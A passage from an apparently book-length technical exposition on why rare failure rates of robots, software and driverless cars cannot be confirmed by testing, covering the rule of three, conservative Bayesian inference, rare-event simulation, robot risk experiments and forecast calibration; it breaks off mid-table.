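A test of ordinary length can expose a badly wrong risk estimate, but it can't confirm a very small one. For the robot in the corridor, the Gaussian model gave a collision risk of 2.9 in ten million at the one-metre margin. Showing that the risk is that low would take about ten million passes without a collision. But if the true risk were one in 950, as calculated with Student's t distribution, 3,000 passes would almost certainly include a collision, which would be enough to refute the Gaussian estimate.

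All of this assumes that the test passes resemble those in service and that the robot stays the same throughout. Three million passes along a dry, empty pavement give little evidence of how safe the robot would be on a wet pavement outside a school.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, a test needs 299 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one such answer. If the rate is one in 10,000, the test needs 29,956, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

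### The price of another digit

The rule of three only puts an upper limit on the risk. Measuring it takes more work, because the engineer has to wait for injuries to happen. In n passes she expects np injuries, and for a small p the count typically varies by √(np) either way. The relative error of her estimate is therefore

√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

which is one divided by the square root of the expected number of injuries. (Janson and colleagues' formula for simulated collisions was the same.) Each further digit of accuracy makes the error ten times smaller, so it takes a hundred times as many injuries:

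| Relative error | Injuries needed | Passes needed if the risk is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |

If a robot calculates the risk of injury as 0.00213 per pass, an engineer would need a relative error of about 0.2% to justify the last digit. That would take roughly 85 million passes and 180,000 injuries, and nobody would run that experiment. The last digit comes from the robot's model, and its accuracy depends entirely on the model.

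### A million years of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) does this kind of calculation for software that people's lives depend on, such as the software that controls aircraft. Software faults are there from the start rather than caused by wear, and the same input in the same circumstances produces the same mistake. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so engineers can treat the failures as random.

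Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, close to the standard required in civil aviation. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one unit on test, about 114,000 years with ten units, and 114 years with 10,000.

A single failure would also provide little evidence. A test that ends at the first failure and rejects only 5% of systems that meet the target would accept more than half of systems ten times worse than the target. Waiting for three failures would cut that share to about 1%, but the test would take 342 years with 10,000 units.

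Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If it received one input a day, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip, and a robot that replans several times a second has little.

A target of one failure per billion flight hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail in this way. The fleet therefore needs a rate this low, even though nobody can measure it before the aircraft enter service.

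### Repairs and spare programs

When a program fails a test, engineers usually find the fault, fix it and start the test again. A *reliability growth model* uses the record of failures to predict how reliable the program has become, so engineers might not have to test the final version for a million years.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, each fix cut the probability of failure per input by a factor of about four. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But rarer faults would take longer to find, and the wait for the 23rd would be about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend from the first few fixes continues until the target is reached, which nobody could check.

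Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in testing a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that ratio had risen to 70. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

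A repair can also add a new fault. Most growth models assume that repairs work, but in a safety-critical system the new fault could be worse than the old one. Testing can rule that out only if the repaired program runs for a long time without a failure, which brings back the original problem.

Redundancy looked more promising, because it works well for hardware. In the software version, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. Suppose each of three programs has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong answer on any run. The system fails if at least two are wrong together. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of that is about

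3 × 0.000001² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run a second, that comes to about one failure in 100 million hours, and an engineer would only have to test each program to a failure rate of one in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program gets 10% of those wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence predicts that two given programs will fail together on one in a million. Instead they fail together on one in 10,000, even if separate teams wrote them without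 any contact. Two separately trained pedestrian detectors on a robot could likewise both miss a child in a dark coat at dusk.

A reasonable amount of testing may not reveal that programs tend to fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Experiments can therefore disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they can't confirm it for extremely reliable ones. Butler and Finelli called this "a terrible bind" and saw two unappealing ways out: lower the reliability requirement, or give up on establishing it by experiment.

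### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other kinds of evidence could make up the difference. They used Bayes' rule, so their answers are probabilities about the system itself. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the weight on a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over those weights gives

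P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. For a 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

Someone who starts out more confident in the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that initial confidence. In one example, an observer wants to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. One starting belief that leads to this conclusion already gave the system a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

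The starting belief therefore needs its own evidence, such as the developer's track record. If all n systems built with a method have been ultra-reliable, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will fall short. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that someone has established that each earlier system really was ultra-reliable, and that the new system is the same kind of project.

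Engineers can also calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. This works for components that wear out, but the calculation usually assumes the design is correct, so it leaves out design mistakes. Mathematical proofs can rule out some of those mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problem at the time. A proof can contain an error, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

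Mechanical engineers have another method that works poorly for software. They build a bridge to carry far more weight than it will need to, and if it holds 100 tonnes, they can be fairly sure it will hold 50. Software has no comparable measure of load. A program can handle a thousand complicated inputs and still fail on a simple one with an unusual combination of values. Similarly, a robot may cope with a crowded station but fail to recognise a man carrying a mirror.

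Combining several kinds of evidence raises the reliability that an engineer can justify, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect it to do so by several orders of magnitude. They note that engineers can avoid the problem by designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on a nearly perfect program. British guidance for nuclear power stations told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Any further safety had to come from separate equipment. On a delivery robot, a mechanical speed limit could provide some of that safety. But it can be hard to work out how reliable the software still needs to be, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a cautious designer may overstate the requirement and face the original problem again.

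### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well, it would have to drive

3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. That was far beyond any test fleet in 2016, though driverless taxis have since covered distances on that scale in commercial service.

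Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, an investigator needs about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles of driving.

These distances depend on how rare the harm is. Testing for an injury a hundred times as common as a death takes a hundredth of the mileage, so a fleet can show much sooner that it causes few minor injuries. That would be indirect evidence about deaths, since a car could avoid many small bumps and still be worse at avoiding the rare crashes that kill people. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change. If the company updates the software every few weeks, someone has to justify counting the miles driven on earlier versions.

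### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini showed how much the conclusion drawn from testing depends on the observer's prior beliefs. *Conservative Bayesian inference* limits the effect of unjustified beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify them all. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs she has evidence for. The result is the least favourable conclusion that any full set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

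Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the basic version. Before the test, the assessor has confidence q that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious goal g. She wants to show that it is no higher than a looser limit b. If n trials pass without a failure, her confidence in the looser limit should be at least

q(1 − g)ⁿ / [q(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − b)ⁿ]

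The formula comes from the least favourable case that fits her beliefs. In that case, the system either only just meets the goal or has a failure probability only just above the limit. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart by testing.

In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. By this formula, she needs about 20,500 demands without a failure to reach 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If she starts with only 50% confidence, she needs about 32,700, so a prior belief this weak doesn't reduce the testing required.

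The reduction in testing can be larger for cars. Someone who is already 90% confident that a driverless car is a hundred times safer than a human driver would need about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe. But most of that reduction comes from the initial 90% confidence, which few people would have before seeing the car drive.

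The basic formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this, for example because a car that makes one mistake in sudden fog may well make several more. A long run of successes can then eventually *lower* the assessor's confidence. If failures come in clusters, an unreliable system can go a very long time without failing, and the longer the run of successes, the better clustering explains it. The run might also mean that the test cases were too easy or that the equipment that records failures is broken.

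An isolated failure can therefore help in the end, because it shows that the test can produce and detect one and that the system can recover. The failure still lowers the assessor's confidence at first, and she needs many more successes to regain it. Confidence doesn't collapse in this way for a system simple enough to have no faults, such as some reactor shutdown systems. Salako and Zhao don't think anyone can claim that driving software is fault-free, since it relies on imperfect machine learning.

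The number of tests needed also depends greatly on how detailed the prior belief is. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start with an assessor who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. To be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands, she needs 4,602 demands without a failure. They then keep only the probability she assigns to each of three ranges and assume the worst about the rest of her belief. She now needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands for the same claim, depending on where the ranges lie. For two other claims that also required 4,602 demands under the full belief, she needs between about 41,000 and 52,000.

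So roughly nine-tenths of the testing in the conservative version takes the place of detailed prior beliefs that the assessor may have had no reason to hold. Conservative inference makes it harder to include such details unnoticed. The result still depends on prior beliefs, though, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability even the partial beliefs will strongly influence it.

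Poor records can make a cautious method too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or steps in. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a real danger. Suppose it fails once after a long clean run, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the two kinds of failure combined. If the log shows which kind occurred, the most sceptical reading is that a good monitor would almost never fail that way, so this one must be bad. The assessor's guaranteed confidence then falls to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

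If the log records only that "a failure" occurred, she can't draw that conclusion, and a finite number of successes restores her confidence, so she ends up more confident with less information. Setting a separate minimum for each kind of failure avoids the collapse to zero, but she then needs evidence for both minimums. Classifying the failures also takes judgement. If the car brakes and nothing happens, for example, somebody has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

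### Making rare failures common

Simulation avoids the injuries and the wait, but with plain random sampling, as in road testing, rarer failures take more trials to estimate. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give the example of a failure with a probability of one in 100,000. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 100 failures, which requires about ten million runs.

*Subset simulation* reaches the rare failure through a series of commoner events. To estimate how often a simulated robot hits a pedestrian, an engineer could run 20,000 encounters and keep the tenth with the smallest gap between the two. She then generates new encounters by making small random changes to those, rejecting any with a gap larger than the cut-off. She keeps the closest tenth of the new set and repeats the process until collisions are common. If it takes five stages, each with a probability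 of 0.1, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

and the whole calculation has used about 100,000 runs instead of ten million.

For this to work, the engineer needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. The gap is a reasonable choice when collisions develop gradually, but a poor one when a child runs out from behind a van, because runs that come close to that kind of collision may look ordinary. The method could then use all its runs refining near misses with adults, and so underestimate the risk.

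Wang and colleagues replace the hand-made measure with one learned from examples of failures and normal behaviour. For a program that misread handwritten digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the traditional method's. They also estimated how often users would trick a language model into breaking its safety rules, and came within 2.6% of the reference values on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the result shows good agreement but can't establish accuracy to within 2.6%. The measure that worked best on the digits did worse on the language model. A learned measure also needs examples of failure, so it is hard to use for a kind of failure that has never happened.

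Like extra Monte Carlo draws, faster sampling can't correct mistakes in the simulator itself.

*Scenario testing* saves effort by choosing the situations in advance, either in simulation or on a test track. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all scenarios, of

how often the scenario occurs × how often the robot fails in it

Suppose a child steps out from behind a van once in 100,000 passes, and the robot must not hit a child this way more than once in ten million passes. The engineer then has to show that the robot hits the child in at most 1% of such encounters. By the rule of three, 300 staged encounters with a dummy would be enough if none ended in a collision, whereas ordinary driving would take 30 million passes without one.

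That saving depends on how accurate her figure of one in 100,000 is. If the true frequency is one in 10,000, the risk is ten times higher and the staged tests won't reveal it. The dummy also has to move enough like a child. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument by Zhao and colleagues that scenario testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop and for estimating how much risk remains and how closely a simulator matches the road.

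The list of scenarios also has to be complete. As with the simulator in He and colleagues' approach, a single omitted situation can invalidate the limit. The engineer could look for missing situations by watching robots in ordinary service, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. But she would have to watch about three million passes to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million situation even once.

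## Experiments with robots that act on estimated risk

Staged encounters can also show whether acting on a risk estimate changes the outcome, which is easier to establish than how rarely a robot fails. An experimenter can put a robot in front of a known hazard, let it act on an estimate of the risk, and compare the result with that of a robot using a different estimate or none. If the hazard causes trouble often enough, a few dozen runs may reveal a difference. Bengio and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their simulated slot machine, and others have made it with real and simulated robots.

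### A robot that rescued other robots

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) reports an early experiment of this kind with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One of them, called A after Asimov, had to cross a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena without driving into a hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a human. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it turned away from anything its infrared sensors detected nearby. A could therefore save H by getting in its way.

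Every half second, a program called a consequence engine simulated about 30 moves that A could make, looking ten seconds ahead and predicting where both robots would end up. It ran on a laptop, because A's own computer was too weak. To explain the method, Winfield and colleagues score the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
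| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 (falls into the hole) |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 (falls into the hole) |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 (collides with A) |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 (falls into the hole) |

If the human is equally safe whatever robot A does, it picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the move least dangerous to the human, which here means causing a minor collision to prevent a fall. The scores measure the severity of harm but not its probability, and A treats the single simulated outcome of each move as certain.

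A avoided the hole in every run on its own and steered H away from it in every run with H, though Winfield and colleagues don't report how many runs there were. They then added another stand-in, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

Winfield gives those counts in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) and explains the 14 failures. A had time to save one of the two robots, but it set off towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost the time it needed to reach either. A correctly predicted that both robots were heading for the hole, but the two rescues looked about equally good, and a more accurate estimate of the danger would still have shown a near tie. A had no rule for breaking a tie or sticking to a choice. Winfield deliberately left out such a rule, partly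 because he thought ethicists should decide what it should be. In the other 19 runs, small accidental differences in position and timing were enough to break the tie.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes two later versions. One replaced the scores with logical rules that compared outcomes by their severity and by who suffered them. The other ran on Nao humanoid robots and added up weighted scores for the human's closeness to danger, the robot's closeness to danger, and the robot's closeness to its goal. Closeness to danger is easy to compute, but it is not a probability of harm.

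### Two test walks after an injury

Winfield's robot had exact information about its own abilities, which a robot with a failing knee motor lacks. The damaged robot could find out whether it can still climb stairs by trying them, but it might fall. Iqbal and Kumar (2026) looked for a safer way in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*. They simulated two walking robots made by Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and the two-legged H1. Each robot had up to three weakened leg joints, and could also have an extra load and less grip in its feet.

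The terrain included stairs, boxes, steep slopes and rough ground. Iqbal and Kumar called a terrain hazardous if damaged robots crossed it between 5% and 80% of the time, which gave nine hazards for the Go2 and eight for the H1. Instead of trying every hazard, the robot made two short test walks on easier ground, such as a flat floor or a gentle slope. It recorded whether it got across, how long it took, how much energy it used, how much its body pitched and how often its motors reached their limits. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicted its chance of crossing each hazard. The model had learned from 200 other damaged robots that had tried both the easy ground and the hazards, and it gave more weight to those whose test walks resembled the new robot's.

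Iqbal and Kumar measured the predictions by their *AUC*, or "area under the curve". The curve shows how many successful and failed crossings a planner would accept as it lowers the predicted chance of success it requires. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen successful crossing a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

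For example, suppose the model predicted success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for two crossings that succeeded, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two that failed. Of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, the model ranks three correctly and one incorrectly (0.6 for a success and 0.7 for a failure), so the AUC is 0.75. Halving every prediction would leave the order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. As Iqbal and Kumar point out, a high AUC shows that the model can distinguish worse hazards from milder ones, but not that its probabilities are right.

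They tested 100 new robots of each type. The numbers of crossings and falls are averages per robot:

| Source of the prediction | Go2 crossings | Go2 falls | Go2 AUC | H1 crossings | H1 falls | H1 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance before the damage | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Average of damaged robots | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two walks on flat ground | 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
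| Two chosen test walks | 2 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Every hazard four times | 36 | 17.5 | 0.87 | 32 | 15.9 | 0.85 |
| Every hazard eight times | 72 | 36.1 | 0.89 | 64 | 31.4 | 0.87 |

Two chosen walks were enough to rank the hazards about as well as trying each one four times. They led to fewer than one fall for every ten robots, compared with 16 to 18 falls per robot for the repeated trials. Most of the improvement came from observing the damaged robot at all, since two walks on a flat floor already raised the AUC to 0.81 and 0.84. Using the robot's record from before the damage was worse than using the average across robots.

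### From a ranking to a route

To test whether a better ranking leads to better decisions, Iqbal and Kumar also gave each robot a choice of three routes. The direct route had three hazards, the mixed route had one hazard and three easy stretches, and the detour had six easy stretches. The robot could also decline the mission. A route counted as feasible if the product of the success rates on its parts was at least 0.7.

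Researchers compared planners that predict outcomes with one that learned only which option the best-informed planner would choose. In their example, the planner that learned only choices gives the mixed route a score of 0.62 and the detour 0.25. If the mission's risk limit becomes stricter, the only possible adjustment is to require more confidence in its top choice, so it ends up declining to choose. A planner that predicts outcomes can switch to the detour, because it gives the detour a feasibility score of 0.97 and the mixed route 0.84.

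With a 5% limit on choosing infeasible routes, the planner that predicted success on each terrain declined 7.7% of missions on the Go2 and 36.4% on the H1, compared with 31.8% and 56.6% for the plain chooser. Training the chooser with a fixed penalty for infeasible routes closed much of the gap, but the best penalty on the Go2 rose from 0.3 to 1 to 10 as the limit tightened from 10% to 5% to 2%. In Ono's work, too, each limit on failure implied its own penalty.

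The 5% limit is a share of all missions, including declined ones. On the H1, the plain chooser picked an infeasible route in 4.5% of all missions, which is within the limit. But it accepted only 43.4% of missions, so about one in ten of the routes it took was infeasible. For the planner that predicted outcomes, the figure was about one in sixteen. The limit also doesn't cap the number of falls, because it applies only to the choice of route. The robot tried each crossing only twice from each starting position, and a route counted as feasible if it succeeded both times on every stretch. A stretch where it really fails 30% of the time would pass that test about half the time.

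Iqbal and Kumar tested only simulated robots, and they assembled each route from separate crossings instead of having a robot walk the whole route. This assumes that a stumble on the stairs doesn't affect how the robot crosses the next slope. The test robots also had the same kinds of damage as the robots used to train the model. When 80 more simulated Go2s had worse damage than any of those, the planners declined 45% to 61% of missions. That kept infeasible choices below 5% on average, but the planners' statistical guarantee doesn't cover robots like these.

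### Testing a box before lifting it

A robot arm has a similar problem, because its camera may not show how heavy or slippery a box is. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, designed a filter that checks a planned lift in simulation and, if the result is too uncertain, makes the robot test the box first.

In an example from Johansson and colleagues, one simulated arm picks up a box and hands it to another. The filter first simulates the whole movement with a best guess for the box's mass and friction, and finds the moments when the grip or the motors come closest to failing. It then recalculates only those moments for many other combinations of mass and friction, which is much faster than simulating the whole movement each time. Johansson and colleagues used two moments and 2,304 combinations, from 48 masses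 and 48 friction values.

For each possible box, the filter divides the load by the most the grip or motor can take, so a score of 1 means the box is about to slip or a motor has reached its limit. The filter averages the scores, giving more weight to more likely boxes, and approves the lift if the average is below 0.75 at every moment checked. The original estimates gave averages of 0.733 for the grip, which passed, and 0.781 for the motors, which didn't. After the test, the averages fell to 0.319 and 0.367, so the filter approved the lift.

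But no robot tested the box. Johansson and colleagues imitated the effect of a test by entering new figures. They cut the standard deviation of the mass from 0.8 to 0.1 and that of the friction from 0.5 to 0.2. They also lowered the central estimate of the mass by 20% and raised that of the friction by 60%. The lower scores therefore come partly from better information and partly from a box that is easier to lift. A real test might have revealed a heavy, slippery box, and the filter should then have refused the lift with more confidence than before. This is a single worked example, so it doesn't show how often such a test would prevent a dropped box.

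The average can also hide a serious risk. Suppose the box has a 30% chance of being at the point of slipping, with a score of 1, and a 70% chance of being comfortably held, with a score of 0.5. The average is 0.65, so the filter would approve the lift. A chance constraint on slipping or a CVaR limit on the score would be stricter.

### A CVaR limit on a learned planner

In *Risk-Guided Diffusion*, Thakker, Patnaik and colleagues (2025) used a CVaR limit on a physical robot. They want robots to explore places such as Jupiter's moon Europa, where a person on Earth can't intervene in time. They use a planner called NoMaD, a neural network trained on driving data from many different robots. Given camera images and a picture of the goal, it refines a random set of waypoints step by step into a path.

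The researchers added a separate program that maps the ground and estimates how difficult it would be for this robot to cross. Because the map is uncertain, each path has a range of possible difficulty scores, and the program calculates the CVaR, the average score in the worst cases. If a path exceeds the limit during refinement, the planner draws new random values, moves the path back towards its previous version, or shrinks it towards standing still. The last option assumes that a stationary robot is safe, which is more reasonable on an empty slope than on a busy pavement.

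They tested this with Spot, a four-legged robot, on an easy and a hard course in an outdoor area built to resemble Mars. A safety failure meant that the robot fell or stepped on a high-risk hazard. The original NoMaD failed in every run, so the useful comparison is with a version that had extra training on about an hour of local driving:

| Planner | Easy: safety failures | Easy: goal reached | Hard: safety failures | Hard: goal reached |
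|---|---|---|---|---|
| With extra training | 30% | 70% | 48.57% | 25.92% |
| With the CVaR limit | 6.67% | 66.67% | 14.28% | 23.07% |

The limit cut safety failures by a factor of about four on the easy course and three on the hard one, and the robot reached the goal almost as often as without it. On the hard course, it reached the goal less than a quarter of the time. The robot would avoid an obstacle, lose sight of the goal and fail to find it again.

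Thakker and colleagues don't state the number of runs, but a failure rate of 6.67% would fit one failure in 15. If there were 15 runs, a robot with a true failure rate of 28% would still have about a 5% chance of failing at most once, and 28% is hardly better than the 30% rate without the limit. The similar improvement on the hard course makes it less likely that the result was luck.

Their simulation also tested a simpler filter that cuts a path short just before the first predicted collision. Neither the filter nor the new method had any safety failures in simulation, and the filter reached the goal in 46.67% of runs, compared with 50% for the new method. They didn't report results for the filter on the physical courses or compare CVaR with another measure, such as the average cost. The trials are therefore good evidence that checking the ground helped, but weak evidence that CVaR was the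 right way to do it. The new method did less well on the physical courses, where it controlled a different robot and failed in 7% and 14% of runs.

### Checking instructions and scenes for hazards

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided in advance what the hazard was. Robots controlled by large AI models may receive almost any instruction, so some designers use another AI model to check whether each instruction is safe. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on robot arms controlled by models such as GPT-6 Astra. The checking model, Jev, receives the instruction and the current camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The task can start if the score is above 0.5. In one task, the instruction is to put a phone in a bowl, and the bowl contains water.

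In 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, Jev judged about 81% of the instructions correctly. But approving every instruction would have scored about 62%, because most of them were safe, and Jev blocked only about half of the unsafe ones. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, was right 86% of the time but took about 12 seconds per decision, compared with 2 seconds or less for Jev.

Jev did worse with a physical arm, where it was right 73% of the time with one controlling model and 67% with another. Zhu and colleagues suspect that poorer camera images caused the lower accuracy. There were 13 physical tasks with one run each, and two of the tasks had two instructions, so Jev gave 11 and 10 correct answers out of 15. Ten of the 15 instructions were safe, so approving everything would also have scored 67%.

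Jev also checked individual movements in simulation, and 98% to 100% of the ones it approved were safe, but the more capable controlling models rarely proposed unsafe movements. Nobody could tell whether the movements Jev blocked were unsafe, because the arm never made them.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test using recordings. Three fairly small AI models were given 34,912 frames from robots moving around people and obstacles, and had to classify each scene as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct answer depended mainly on distance. For one robot, for example, a scene was unsafe if a pedestrian was closer than 0.6 m.

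The best accuracy was 73.4%. Since 71.6% of the frames were safe, a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419, in any version of the test. This measure is somewhat harsh, because a model that called an unsafe scene "potentially unsafe" would still have given a warning, and the researchers hadn't told the models which distances counted as unsafe. But the models often missed potentially unsafe frames too. With camera images alone, the most accurate model recognised 31% of them. Adding the robot's speed and laser readings raised this to 50%.

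### What a few dozen runs can detect

Laboratory trials work well for comparing two planners when failures are common. If the true failure rates on the easy Mars course were 30% without the CVaR limit and 6.67% with it, about 42 runs with each planner would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A robot used near people should fail far less often. If the rates were 4.5 in a million and one in a million, the same proportional improvement, the comparison would take about 3.5 million runs with each planner.

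A method that cuts common failures by a factor of four may do the same for rare ones if both have the same cause. A better map of loose rock, for example, should prevent both slight slips and bad falls. But a failure that remains after the common ones have gone is likely to be one that the estimate missed, and improving the estimate for other hazards won't affect it. These trials counted falls, bad routes, unsafe instructions and small robots driving into an imaginary hole, but none measured injuries to people.

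A robot's risk estimate may also miss hazards that nobody anticipated. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program to detect harm in each simulated task, but they had a person review every run because they couldn't list every possible hazard beforehand. A reviewer can notice an unlisted hazard if it occurs during the trial. Winfield's robot A had the hole's location only because the researchers had supplied it. If there had been another hole whose location they hadn't supplied, the consequence engine would have given a path straight across it a danger score of zero.

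## How precise and how well calibrated stated probabilities are

Those trials tested risk estimates by the decisions they led to. An engineer can also check the estimates directly by comparing many stated probabilities with what happened. Psychologists have long done this with people, and researchers now do it with AI models.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a robot passes ten pedestrians and estimates, each time, the probability that the pedestrian will step into its path. These results are invented:

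| Stated probability | Forecasts | Times the pedestrian stepped out | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

A *calibration curve* plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. If the two always match, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Here the 20% forecasts are on the diagonal and the 80% forecasts are below it, which suggests that the robot's high estimates are too high. But there are only five 80% forecasts, and even if 80% were exactly right, three or fewer of the five pedestrians would step out about a quarter of the time.

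The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.22

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Changing the 80% forecasts to 60% would improve the robot's score to 0.20. A robot that forecast 40% for every pedestrian would be perfectly calibrated, because four of the ten stepped out, but it would score 0.24 because its forecasts would not distinguish those who stepped out from those who didn't.

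If the true probability is p and the robot states q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is tiny when harm is rare. Suppose the true risk is 0.002 and the robot states 0.0002, ten times too low. Its expected Brier score is only 0.16% worse than if it had stated the true risk. Its expected *logarithmic score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, would be about 19% worse. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a robot's small probabilities are right.

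By the same formula, the last digits barely affect the score. Even if 0.00213 were exactly right, rounding it to 0.002 would add less than 0.00000002 to the expected Brier score.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Coarser rounding can do measurable damage. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were favourable.

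In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe this case and test the usual defence of such wording, that world politics is too complicated for finer estimates to mean anything. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores.

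A forecast of 2%, for example, becomes 7% with seven bins, 17% with three and 25% with two. Seven bins imitate a set of phrases like "very unlikely", three imitate low, medium and high confidence, and two imitate a bare "we judge that". The table gives median scores, and the percentages are how much worse the rounded forecasts did on the median question:

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
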